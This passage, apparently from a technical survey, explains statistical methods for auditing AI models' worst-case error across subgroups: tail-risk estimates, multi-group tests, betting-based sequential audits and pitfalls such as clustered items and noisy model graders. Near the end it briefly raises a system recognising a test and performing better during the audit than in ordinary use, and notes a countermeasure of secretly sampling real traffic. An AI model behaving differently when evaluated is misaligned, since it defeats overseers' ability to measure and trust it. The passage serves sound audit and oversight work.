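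The other main experiment tested whether worst-case estimates on old data can predict which model will hold up on new data. The models sorted satellite images into 62 types of land use. Li and colleagues estimated the worst-case loss on 11,483 images from before 2013, then checked accuracy on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. They compared conventional networks with a model based on CLIP, which was pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs. All had an accuracy of about 60% on the old images. The CLIP-based model had the lowest estimated worst-case loss and the highest accuracy on the new images, at 56% against 51% to 53% for the others. On new images from Africa, its accuracy was 38% against 31% to 33%.

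Two further comparisons, each between a conventional network and a CLIP-based model of similar accuracy, gave the same ranking:

| Model | Accuracy, old images | Average loss, old images | Estimated worst-case loss, α = 10% | Accuracy, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 47% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 48% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 40% |
| CLIP-based | 51% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 48% |
| VGG-11 | 51% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 45% |

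The loss here is cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so the worst-case figures partly measure overconfidence. In the main experiment, the CLIP-based model originally had an average loss of 1.6. Li and colleagues raised it to match the other models by changing the temperature, a setting that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Making them less extreme raises the loss on easy images but lowers it on confident mistakes, so the adjustment could have reduced the model's worst-case loss. Temperature doesn't affect accuracy, so the CLIP-based model's advantage on new images is real, but the size of the gap in worst-case loss is harder to interpret.

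μ̂ also underestimated the most extreme losses, more so for a conventional network than for the CLIP-based model. In this case a better μ̂ would probably have widened the gap. For an auditor of error rates, a bigger limitation is that the paper leaves a thorough study of the 0-1 loss to future work.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their worst-case estimate against a second hospital. They evaluated a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 10,000 emergency patients from Hospital A, where doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients. Hospital B had similar patients, but its doctors ordered the test for 23%. The test rate was also 23% among the 39% of Hospital A patients on whom the model performed worst, and the model's estimated accuracy for them was roughly equal to its actual accuracy at Hospital B. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison.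 A worst-case estimate only has to be no higher than the accuracy at the new hospital, so the two were close partly because Hospital B happened to be nearly as bad as the worst case.

### How the choice of attributes can empty the claim

Each attribute added to Z enlarges the family. With too many attributes, the worst-case error becomes nearly as uninformative as it is over all possible subsets.

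In the extreme case, Z contains all the model's inputs and also the correct label. Z then determines whether the model is right, so μ(Z) is either 0 or 1. If the overall error is e, the worst α share of the population contains as many mistakes as will fit:

W(α) = min(1, e/α).

Any model with an overall error of 5% has a worst-case error of 100% at α = 5%, 50% at α = 10% and 25% at α = 20%, whether its mistakes fall on one community or are scattered at random. Leaving the label out of Z doesn't always change this, because if a photograph determines its label, a Z that contains the whole photograph also determines whether the model is right.

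A label can still be a sensible part of a coarser Z. In the satellite data, some types of land use are much harder to recognize than others, and Li and colleagues combined the label with the image's location, year and cloud cover. Together, these attributes don't determine the model's answer, so the formula above doesn't apply. But adding the label sharply raised the estimated worst-case loss for all the models, even when the only other attributes were region and year. An auditor who reports such a figure should say that the subgroups are partly defined by the correct label, which nobody knows when the model is in use.

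An auditor can avoid an empty claim by choosing, before seeing the results, attributes that describe differences they would act on. The same goes for α. For warfarin, Li and colleagues suggest 5%, the share of the smallest group formed by race among patients aged 50 or over. The resulting claim covers every group of that size, including arbitrary mixes of patients that no one would recognize as a group, and they acknowledge that this may be too conservative.

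Subbaswamy and colleagues narrow the family of subgroups further by letting the auditor name attributes whose distribution must stay the same as in the whole population. In the sepsis study, these were age, sex and whether the patient had sepsis, and only the tests that clinicians ordered could vary. Without this restriction, the worst subgroup had a very different age distribution, so its poor results would have been weak evidence about testing practices.

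### A test for very many intersecting groups

Twenty yes-or-no attributes define about a million groups. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) studies how much data it takes to decide whether any disparity exists among so many groups. It measures each group's gap as the absolute difference between the group's rate of errors (or favourable decisions) and the average rate. The null hypothesis is that every gap is zero.

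They prove that a test based on the largest gap needs a sample that grows in proportion to N/ε², where N is the number of equally common groups and ε is the gap to be detected. They therefore replace the largest gap with the average gap over the worst groups, up to a total mass α (written 1 − α in their paper). The average can't exceed the largest gap, so if the average is at least ε, some group's gap is too.

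The test needs less data because it estimates the variance of error rates across groups rather than each group's rate. If the average gap in the tail is ε, this variance is at least α × ε², and the test reports a disparity when its estimate exceeds half that value. Two examples from the same group are enough to contribute to the estimate, since the chance that the model errs on both is the square of the group's error rate. As in the birthday problem, such pairs start to appear in a random sample when its size reaches about the square root of N.

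With equally weighted groups, the sample size needed is at most of the order of

√N / (ε² α) + 1 / (ε⁴ α²).

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that no test based on independent random draws can avoid the √N dependence. An auditor who can request examples from particular groups can avoid it by picking groups at random and taking two examples from each. This takes on the order of 1/(ε⁴ α²) examples, regardless of the number of groups, provided each group is a small enough part of the whole.

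These formulas omit constants, and the other factors are large. For twenty attributes, a gap of ten percentage points and α = 10%, they give about 105 million examples for the largest gap, two million for the relaxed test and one million with chosen groups. Even a sample size that is independent of the number of groups can therefore be large. Large, widespread disparities are easier to find. In a simulation with 1,024 equally common groups, where a fifth of the groups had a rate of 5% and the rest 50%, the test with chosen groups was almost perfect with 100 examples.

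Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate that with 50,000 examples and a gap of ten points, an auditor can handle at most about 2^17.6 groups (200,000) when testing the largest gap and 2^25.2 (39 million) when testing the worst tenth. Both figures are only the points where their proof of impossibility stops applying, although they describe the second as the number of groups for which reliable testing is possible. A "reliable" test here can be wrong 45% of the time. Their printed formula seems to give nearly 2^30 for the second figure.

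A positive result from this test shows that error rates differ between groups, but it doesn't identify which groups differ or put a lower bound on any group's error rate. Because the gaps are absolute values, the result could come from groups on which the model does unusually well. A negative result doesn't rule out a severe failure in a single group. If one of 1,024 equally common groups has an error rate 90 percentage points above average and the others are all nearly equal, the average gap over the worst tenth is only about one point.

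## Audits that choose their test cases as they go

Most of the bounds described so far require the auditor to choose a sample size before seeing any results. But people who test language models often try some prompts, read the answers, move to a topic where the model seems weak and stop when they have seen enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* cites practitioners' guides that recommend test suites of only 10 to 50 cases. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing a question once the estimate for it is precise or stable enough. In a 200-question evaluation, the tool removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials, depending on the setting.

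### Why repeated looks break a fixed-sample bound

Suppose the limit on error is 15% and a subgroup's true error is exactly 15%, so the model is just within the limit. An auditor who draws 50 members and computes the exact 95% lower bound once will wrongly fail the model at most 5% of the time. If the auditor instead recomputes the bound after every draw and fails the model as soon as the bound exceeds 15%, the chance of wrongly failing it within 50 draws is about 16%, by the binomial distribution. If the auditor tested twenty disjoint subgroups this way, each with a true error of 15%, the chance of wrongly failing the model on at least one would be about 97%.

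With no limit on the number of items, a false accusation is practically certain. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that this happens with most standard tests and is hard to detect afterwards because published results rarely mention the intermediate checks. The practice is common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant.

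A Bonferroni correction could cover the repeated looks if the auditor fixed the number of looks and the list of subgroups in advance, but an auditor who thinks up new subgroups along the way has no such list. *CELEUS* (2026) points out that confidence intervals from methods built for adaptive testing are also generally not valid if the evaluator keeps checking the interval and stops when it looks right.

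### Betting against the model

Another kind of evidence, based on betting, lets the auditor check the results at any time. A hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that the model will make mistakes. The odds are fair for a model whose error is exactly at the limit. If the model's error is within the limit, the gambler can't expect to make money, so a large gain is evidence that the error is above it. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) uses this idea to monitor whether a deployed system treats two groups equally.

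The likelihood ratio gives a simple bet. With a limit of 15%, the gambler might bet on an error rate of 30%. Each case then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

0.30 / 0.15 = 2 if the model is wrong, and

0.70 / 0.85 ≈ 0.82 if the model is right.

If the chosen subgroup has an error of exactly 15%, the average factor is 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.82 = 1. If its error is lower, the average factor is below 1. Suppose the model gets seven cases wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong and wrong:

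| Case | Result | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 2.0 |
| 2 | right | 1.6 |
| 3 | wrong | 3.3 |
| 4 | wrong | 6.6 |
| 5 | right | 5.4 |
| 6 | wrong | 10.9 |
| 7 | wrong | 21.7 |

For an error probability α of 5%, the gambler needs a wealth of 1/α = 20, so the auditor can stop after the seventh case and report a failure. This threshold comes from a result Jean Ville published in 1939. If the model is within the limit, no bet has a positive expected gain, so a gambler who stops on reaching 20 still has an average wealth of at most 1 on stopping. The chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20, because wealth is never negative and a higher chance would push the average above 1.

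This argument allows the auditor to choose the next subgroup in any way, including by looking at past results. If every subgroup in the family is within the limit, the average factor is at most 1 whichever one the auditor picks. The auditor can also stop for any reason, or carry on after planning to stop. Statisticians call a running score an e-process if, when the hypothesis under test is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the auditor stops.

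The auditor must fix each bet before seeing the result and draw each case at random from the chosen subgroup. The auditor may choose "questions about drug doses" as the next subgroup but may not pick the hardest question in it, since even a good model gets some questions wrong.

A bet can also be badly sized. If a subgroup's true error is 20%, the model fails, but the bet on 30% still loses money in the long run because it gains only when the error is above about 22%. Betting everything on a mistake would multiply wealth by 1/0.15, or 6.7, each time the model was wrong, but a single correct answer would permanently reduce wealth to zero.

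Sequential tests are flexible and can also save data. Ramdas and Wang consider testing whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. The best test with a fixed sample needs 280 tosses. A sequential test that updates the likelihood ratio after each toss, and stops when it reaches 20 or falls to 0.05, needed about 138 tosses on average if the coin was fair and 139 if it was biased.

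### The model's null and the auditor's null

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues apply this method to unknown subgroups. The auditor sets a limit on error and a minimum subgroup size, such as 5% of the population. At each step, the auditor chooses a subgroup of at least that size, draws a random case from it and scores the model's answer.

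The audit tests two hypotheses at once. The "model's null" is that every subgroup of the minimum mass is within the limit. Rejecting it means that the model fails on at least one subgroup. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor will choose only failing subgroups from case m onward, if not sooner, where m is a search budget the auditor sets in advance. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this particular audit.

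The two nulls can't both be true, since a search can settle on failing subgroups only if some exist. Zhou and colleagues can therefore run both tests at the 5% level without a correction and still have at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting either null. But both nulls can be false, because the auditor may never find a failing subgroup even if one exists.

### Four ways to place the bets

Zhou and colleagues compare four e-processes for the model's null:

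- **LR** is the likelihood ratio with a fixed alternative, like the 30% in the example.
- **LR-UI** replaces the fixed alternative with an estimate of the error rate in the chosen subgroup, updated after every case. The estimate must use only earlier results and must exceed the limit.
- **SR-LR** divides the starting money among many gamblers who begin at different times, each using the fixed alternative.
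- **SR-LR-UI** combines the staggered starts with the updated estimates.

Staggered starts help because an auditor usually needs time to find a weak spot, and the bets placed in the meantime lose money. Suppose the model gets its first thirty cases right, after which the auditor finds a subgroup where it is always wrong. With the bet on 30%, the gambler's wealth has fallen to about 0.003 by then and needs 13 mistakes in a row to reach 20. If 50 gamblers start one case apart with a fiftieth of the money each, those who start late have lost little or nothing, and the total reaches 20 after eight mistakes. Splitting the money makes reaching 20 slower when the auditor finds the failure at once, since most of the money has not yet been bet.

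These choices and the rule for choosing subgroups affect how long the audit takes, but not its validity. For a fixed list of separate subgroups, Kaufmann and colleagues propose a rule called Murphy sampling. Applied to error rates, the rule draws a plausible error rate for every subgroup, given the results so far, and redraws until at least one exceeds the limit. The auditor then tests the subgroup with the highest rate in that draw. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the rule's sampling proportions approach the best possible ones whether or not a failing subgroup exists. Two simpler rules they study are each optimal in only one of those cases.

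### Why a model can't pass before case m

Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, any valid test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting the auditor's null and passing the model, even if the model deserves to pass. Two auditors could choose the same subgroups before case m, but from then on one chooses only failing subgroups and the other does not. Their early data look alike, so a test that passed the model early in more than 5% of the second auditor's audits would do the same in the first auditor's. Passing the model is an error there, so the test would not be valid.

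The test of the auditor's null therefore starts at case m, with the bets reversed so that correct answers earn money. With a limit of 15%, a correct answer can multiply wealth by at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18, so reaching 20 takes at least 19 correct answers in a row. If m is 40, no model can pass before case 58. Proving a failure requires no such wait, and took only seven cases in the example above.

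### What a pass shows

Strictly, rejecting the auditor's null from case m onwards shows only that some subgroup the auditor chose after that point was within the limit. It is not direct evidence about subgroups the auditor never tried. An audit can pass a failing model without making an error in the theorem's sense, because the auditor's null was false.

A pass shows that the model is adequate only if the search is "asymptotically consistent", which Zhou and colleagues define to mean that whenever a failing subgroup exists, the error in the subgroups the search chooses settles above the limit. They prove that the two null hypotheses then become exact opposites as m goes to infinity.

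A consistent search can draw random cases and learn how the error rate depends on the input, or it can borrow an algorithm from bandit problems, in which a gambler looks for the slot machine that pays best. But like an estimated tail average, these methods can miss failures scattered finely among everyone else. The theorem also doesn't specify how large m must be. A search that needs 10,000 cases to find the failure is still consistent, but passing it with m = 40 is almost no evidence that the failure is absent.

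Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a way to measure how much evidence a finite search provides about whether a model is unsafe. Suppose a search reports a problem in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it reports no problem, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the search instead reports a problem in 85% of acceptable models, the same result lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. An auditor needs both rates for this calculation and can estimate them only by running the search on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable.

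### Simulated failures in science questions

Zhou and colleagues' main experiment used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They simulated whether a model would correctly answer each of 448 questions in chemistry, biology and physics, with an accuracy that depended on the subject and educational level. The accuracy limit was 85%, and the minimum mass was 5%. Accuracy in chemistry was 25% to 40% in the setting with the largest failure, 60% to 77% in the setting with the smallest, and 92% to 96% in the setting with no failure. Biology and physics always met the limit. They ran 100 simulated audits of up to 250 cases in each setting.

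The adaptive auditor had no access to a question's subject or level. It predicted where the model would fail using small neural networks, which it trained on numerical representations of the questions' text and updated after every answer. Among the four e-processes, SR-LR-UI detected failures most often. Updating the estimates generally helped, but staggered starts made little difference when the alternative was fixed.

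An auditor told in advance where the failure was could prove it in as few as 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who sampled evenly across known groups, or who used a prediction model trained beforehand on 30 cases, had little power, so they often passed models that had a real failure. This is direct evidence that passing a weak audit doesn't show that a model is adequate.

No method reported a failure when there was none. This is reassuring but adds little to the proof, because zero false alarms in 100 audits is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, and accuracy in chemistry was well above the limit. According to the appendix, the adaptive auditor usually labels the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy, which is not a random draw from a subgroup. This is harmless in the simulation, because every question individually meets the limit in the version without a failure. With real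 questions, the auditor could fail a good model by picking out a handful of questions that the model gets wrong, even if they are too few to form a subgroup of the minimum mass.

Auditors who write their own test cases face a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues note that if a language model generates the cases, a proven failure may belong to a subgroup smaller than the minimum size, and a pass applies only to the generator's version of the population.

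### Real errors in clinical notes

The second experiment used real errors. A hospital's language-model pipeline reads clinical notes and extracts facts about patients' social circumstances in 28 categories, such as housing, substance use and safety. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in every category, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with them in 88% of comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Agreement fell below the chosen limit of 83% in 11 categories. It was lowest for whether a patient was a high priority (58%), the patient's contacts (68%) and the reason for consulting a social worker (69%).

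SR-LR-UI again had the most power and needed the fewest cases, apart from an auditor told in advance which categories did badly. The adaptive auditor learned to sample weaker categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. These results come from 40 repeated audits of up to 400 comparisons each, with m = 40.

This was a fairly easy target, since more than a third of the categories were below the limit. A single category makes up 3.6% of the comparisons, less than the 5% minimum, but the two worst together make up 7% and have an accuracy of about 63%. A narrow failure inside one category would have been harder to find, and if it was small enough, it would have been outside the family. The result also concerns these 81 notes. Comparisons from the same note share a patient and an author, so the 2,268 comparisons carry less information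 about future notes than 2,268 independent ones would.

### A lower bound from many thresholds

The test of the model's null either rejects or fails to reject a single limit on the worst-case error. An auditor who rejects a limit of 15% learns that the worst-case error is above 15%, but not whether it is above 25%. Testing many limits on the same cases gives a lower bound. Zhou and colleagues do not report this result, so the derivation below starts from the properties of e-processes.

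Let θ be the worst-case error over the family. For each possible limit t, a separate imaginary gambler bets against the claim that every subgroup's error is at most t, and Wₙ(t) is that gambler's wealth after n cases. All the gamblers see the same cases, which the auditor chooses freely. The auditor rejects t once Wₙ(t) reaches 1/α, and t stays rejected even if Wₙ(t) later falls.

The bound Lₙ is the highest limit that the auditor can reach by starting from zero and moving up without meeting a limit that is still standing:

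Lₙ = the largest t such that every limit up to t has been rejected by case n.

An error limit therefore counts as rejected only if every smaller limit has been rejected too. If no limit has been rejected, Lₙ is zero.

To see why the bound is valid, suppose that Lₙ exceeds θ at some point. Then every limit up to some value above θ has been rejected, including θ itself. But the claim that every subgroup's error is at most θ is true by definition, so the gambler who bets against it can't expect to make money. Ville's result gives

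P( Lₙ > θ for some n ) ≤ P( Wₙ(θ) reaches 1/α for some n ) ≤ α.

The bound is therefore correct at every sample size simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − α, so the auditor can stop at any time and report the current value. The auditor doesn't need to correct for the infinite number of limits, because the bound can be wrong only if one particular gambler wins. The same argument works for a grid of limits, such as every whole percentage.

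The rule about lower limits matters when the gamblers use different bets, because one of them might wrongly reject 25% when 20% has not been rejected. An auditor who reported the highest rejected limit would have many chances to be wrong. Under the rule, the bound stays below 20% until 20% is rejected too.

For example, take the earlier sequence of five mistakes in seven cases, and suppose that every gambler with a limit below 50% had decided in advance to bet on an error rate of 50%. Their wealth at the end is 0.5⁷ / ( t⁵ × (1 − t)² ):

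| Limit on error | Wealth after seven cases | Rejected at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 965 | yes |
| 15% | 142 | yes |
| 20% | 38 | yes |
| 23% | 20.5 | yes |
| 25% | 14.2 | no |
| 30% | 6.6 | no |

The lower bound is about 23%. If the auditor had fixed one subgroup and a sample size of seven in advance, the exact bound would have been about 34%. The first bound is lower because it has to hold even when the auditor can change subgroups and stop at any time.

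The seven cases can come from several subgroups, but then the bound shows only that some subgroup in the family has an error of at least 23%, not which one. The method also cannot produce an upper bound on the worst-case error, because it gives no information about subgroups the auditor didn't test.

Related bounds already exist for simpler problems. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) tests every threshold to get a lower bound on a single probability, and the bound holds at every sample count. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* gets both lower and upper bounds of this kind by keeping the values that no betting strategy has yet ruled out. The closest result is from Kaufmann and colleagues, who bound the highest of several means at every sample count while the auditor chooses what to sample. Their bound pools results from subgroups that all look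 bad, so it can be tighter than a bound computed from each subgroup alone, but it requires a finite list of subgroups.

### When every subgroup sends data

A hospital that monitors a deployed model may receive new results from every department continuously, so it doesn't have to choose which department to test. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies this case, with one gambler for each of k groups and one new result from every group at each step. It compares three ways of combining the evidence. The Bonferroni method rejects when any one gambler's wealth reaches k/α. The second method averages the gamblers' wealth and the third multiplies it together, and each rejects when the result reaches 1/α.

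Multiplying works best when the model does slightly badly on many groups, and averaging works best when it does very badly on one. With twenty groups, if one gambler has 500 and the rest have 0.5 each, the average is about 25, enough to reject at the 5% level, but the product is below 0.001. If all twenty have 1.2, the average is only 1.2, but the product is 38. Averaging always rejects when the Bonferroni method does, because the average is at least the largest wealth divided by k. All three methods can show that some group fails, but only the Bonferroni method also identifies one.

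### Active auditing of black-box language models

Other adaptive audits try to measure a known disparity with as few queries as possible. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces BAFA, which estimates how much better a model ranks cases in one group than in another. It measures ranking by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. BAFA trains small language models to reproduce the audited model's scores so far. Among the small models that fit those scores, it looks for the ones with the largest and smallest AUC gaps between the groups. It then queries the audited model on the texts where these two disagree most, and repeats.

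On comments from news sites, BAFA needed 144 queries to reduce its average error to 0.02, while stratified sampling needed 5,956. Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately biased the audited model, which had a gap of about 0.14. In a second test, GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from short biographies, and the gap between men and women was 0.02 to 0.045. BAFA needed 340 queries, while stratified sampling needed 1,748. For a looser target of 0.05, the counts were much closer, at 148 and 212.

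These savings are in calls to the model, not in human labels. BAFA assumes that the auditor already has the correct answer and the group for every text in the pool, whereas Zhou and colleagues try to reduce the number of answers that an expert must check. The query counts also come from comparing the estimates with the true gap. A real auditor doesn't know that gap and would instead stop when the interval between the two extreme imitations became narrow enough.

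That interval is not a confidence interval. In the test on news comments it contained the true gap more than 95% of the time, but coverage was lower for GPT-4.1-mini, which the small imitations resemble less. Hartmann and colleagues say that in such cases the interval is "an operational proxy rather than a coverage guarantee". An auditor could use BAFA to estimate the gap between two groups chosen in advance, but to prove that a model fails some unknown subgroup, the auditor would still need a test that remains valid no matter how the search chose its cases.

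## Conditions under which the bounds fail or mislead

The bounds depend on assumptions that an auditor can't always check. The examples must be independent draws from the population the model will serve, the labels must be correct, the auditor must know who belongs to each subgroup, and the model must stay the same. If one of these assumptions fails, a "95%" bound can be wrong much more than 5% of the time, and a larger sample often makes the auditor more confident in a wrong answer.

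### A harmed subgroup outside the family

If the family of subgroups omits the worst-served group, a lower bound on the worst-case error still holds, though it may be too low. An upper bound can give false reassurance, because it covers only the subgroups in the family.

deVadoss uses a result from earlier work that puts a price on such gaps. If the audit never reaches a share ρ of the cases in deployment, the auditor's worst-case regret (the avoidable loss from deciding wrongly where to use the model) is at least ρ/2, however precise the audit is elsewhere. With 10% of cases untested, that is five avoidable failures per 100 tasks.

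A split-sample search or a claim about every subgroup above a given size can narrow the gap between the bound and the true worst-case error, but neither covers a group that no recorded attribute describes.

### A sample that does not match deployment

The bounds can mislead when the audit sample has a different mix of cases from deployment. Suppose a model's error in a subgroup is 5% on routine cases and 40% on complex ones. In deployment, 10% of the subgroup's cases are complex, so its error is 8.5%. If half the cases in an audit sample of 1,000 from the subgroup are complex, the expected number of mistakes is 225, which gives a 95% lower bound of about 20%. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the subgroup's error exceeds a limit of 15%. If the sample had too few complex cases, the bound would tend to be too low.

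deVadoss proves a limit on this kind of error:

difference in failure rates ≤ (distance between the two mixes) × (highest failure rate − lowest failure rate).

The distance is the share of cases that would have to change type to turn one mix into the other. Here it is 40%, and the failure rates differ by 35 points, so the difference in mix can shift the error rate by at most 14 points. Subtracting 14 points from the lower bound leaves about 6%, which is valid but too low to establish a failure. Weighting the results for routine and complex cases by their shares in deployment gives a sharper correction. This works if the error rate within each type is the same in the sample and deployment.

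A developer who supplies the mix has a reason to understate the share of hard cases. deVadoss proposes that developers declare a mix and pay a penalty that grows with the gap between that mix and the traffic a regulator later observes. In this model, a higher penalty reduces the extra failures a false declaration can hide, but in general no finite penalty makes complete honesty the developer's best choice.

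Weighting is harder when the true outcome affects which cases enter the sample. A hospital may learn whether a patient had a disease only if a doctor ordered a test, and doctors may test the patients who seem most ill. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analyse such selection with causal diagrams in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. If selection depends only on the model's inputs or group membership, a model that predicts as well as possible for each subgroup in the selected data also does so in the full population. If selection depends on the outcome together with either of these, the model's risk scores can be accurate for every subgroup in the selected data but wrong by different amounts across subgroups in the full population.

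When only selected cases have labels, the bound can be too high or too low for the full population, and the auditor can't tell which from those cases alone. The auditor has to state an assumption about how selection works or obtain labels for a random sample of the excluded cases.

### Clustered examples

Ten questions written from one template, or ten notes about one patient, usually carry less information than ten unrelated examples. If n examples come in clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster, then

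effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

The denominator is the design effect, which survey statisticians use to plan samples of households or schools. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated a correlation of about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem. Suppose a subgroup's 50 items are five variants of each of ten problems. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.74 = 3.96, so the 50 items provide about as much information as 13 independent ones.

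With 15 mistakes in 50 independent items, the exact lower bound was 19.5%. Four mistakes in 13 items is nearly the same observed rate, but the bound is only about 11%, so the auditor could no longer show that the error rate exceeds 15%.

Ignoring clusters makes lower bounds too high and upper bounds too low more often than the stated confidence allows. In the extreme case, the 50 items are ten questions repeated five times each, and the model answers a question the same way every time. If the true error is 15%, an ordinary lower bound exceeds that in about 18% of audits. With twenty such subgroups and a Bonferroni correction, at least one lower bound is too high in about 64% of audits. The correction accounts for the number of subgroups but not for the clustering that makes each bound fail too often.

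Real benchmarks can come close to this. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The average correlation within a rule is 0.90, so the roughly 5,200 questions amount to an effective sample of about 130. The margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the benchmark can't separate its three leading models.

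One remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, but it needs many clusters. Qiu drew 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time, and cluster bootstrap intervals contained it 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories and 0% of the time when they came from one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ.

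Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from earlier data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on both benchmarks for single-attempt accuracy, but it was as low as 76% for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. In simulations of texts grouped by author, Anglin (2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*) found that formula-based intervals need to use an effective sample size and suitable degrees of freedom.

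An auditor who wants an exact guarantee can keep one randomly chosen item from each template, provided the templates are a random sample and are weighted equally. Three mistakes in ten such items give a lower bound of 8.7%.

Clusters also affect split-sample tests. If variants of one question fall in both halves, the holdout set shares some of the chance variation that made a subgroup look bad in the search. Qiu first split templates within each difficulty level and found that most of the original questions in one part also appeared in the other, as easier or harder versions. The auditor should keep all variants from the same source in one half.

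### Wrong labels and unreliable graders

Many audits of language models use another model to grade the answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the error rate such a grader reports to the true one:

observed error = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true error.

A grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real mistakes that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a model with a true error of 10% has an expected observed error of 18%. With enough data, the auditor would wrongly conclude that this model exceeds a limit of 15%. A grader that misses many mistakes can make a bad model look better than it is. With a TPR of 60% and the same FPR, a true error of 40% appears as 30%.

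Feng and colleagues use a small human-labelled sample to estimate TPR and FPR. Their test for adequacy converts the limit on true error into a limit on observed error, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty in both estimates. Suppose the limit on true error is 15%, and the test uses the first grader above, 10,000 automatic grades and 100 human-labelled examples, 15 of them mistakes. The converted limit is 22%, but the model passes only if its observed error is below about 17%, which corresponds to a true error of about 9%.

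A direct test on the 100 human labels would also require an observed error of about 9%, so the 10,000 automatic grades add nothing here. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human sample. Feng and colleagues derive how good a grader must be to improve on direct testing. Their formula also relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful when the human sample contains only a few mistakes.

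Correcting for a grader's overall error rate doesn't remove errors that differ between subgroups. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a grader's error rates can depend on the material it grades, so an auditor can't in general carry them over from one AI agent to another. The same applies to subgroups. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of answers in standard English and 20% of answers in a dialect, a search for the worst subgroup will tend to select the dialect even when the model serves its speakers equally well. Fresh data won't correct this if the same grader marks it. The paper recommends correcting only where the human-labelled data cover the target, and otherwise reporting a range of possible values.

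A less laborious remedy works for a lower bound. A person checks each mistake the grader flagged in the chosen subgroup, and the auditor counts only the confirmed ones. Mistakes the grader missed can only make the count too low, so the exact lower bound remains valid. An upper bound requires checking the answers the grader accepted, and there are usually many more of those.

Adding more automatic graders helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine language models from seven families were so correlated that the panel was worth about two independent graders. Repeated ratings from the same model add even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on VerifyBench, a set of answers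 to be marked right or wrong.

### A model that changes after the audit

A bound applies only to the system the auditor tested. deVadoss defines that system to include the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits, and proposes recording a digital fingerprint of them so that any change automatically cancels the certificate. After a change, the error on a subgroup may be higher or lower, so neither a lower nor an upper bound is guaranteed to hold.

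Small changes to a model don't always require new labels. The auditor can run the old and new versions on unlabelled cases from the subgroup and count how often their answers differ. If they differ on at most 3% of the subgroup, its error can't have changed by more than three percentage points, so a lower bound of 22% for the old version becomes 19% for the new one. The 3% must be an upper confidence bound on the rate of disagreement, and the two bounds must split the permitted error probability between them.

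Repeated audits also increase the chance of wrongly certifying a system. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent audits if each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. deVadoss considers halving the permitted probability of a wrong pass at each audit, starting from 2.5%, which keeps the total below 5%. But with 100 items per audit and a failure-rate limit of 5%, even an error-free fourth audit could not certify the system. An alternative called α-investing restores some of the allowance after each certificate, but it controls roughly the proportion of certificates that are false, rather than the chance of issuing any false certificate.

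A system that can recognize a test may make fewer mistakes during the audit than in ordinary use, so an upper bound on its error based on the audit could be too low. To prevent this, deVadoss proposes secretly selecting cases from real traffic and grading them afterwards.

### Missing or guessed group membership

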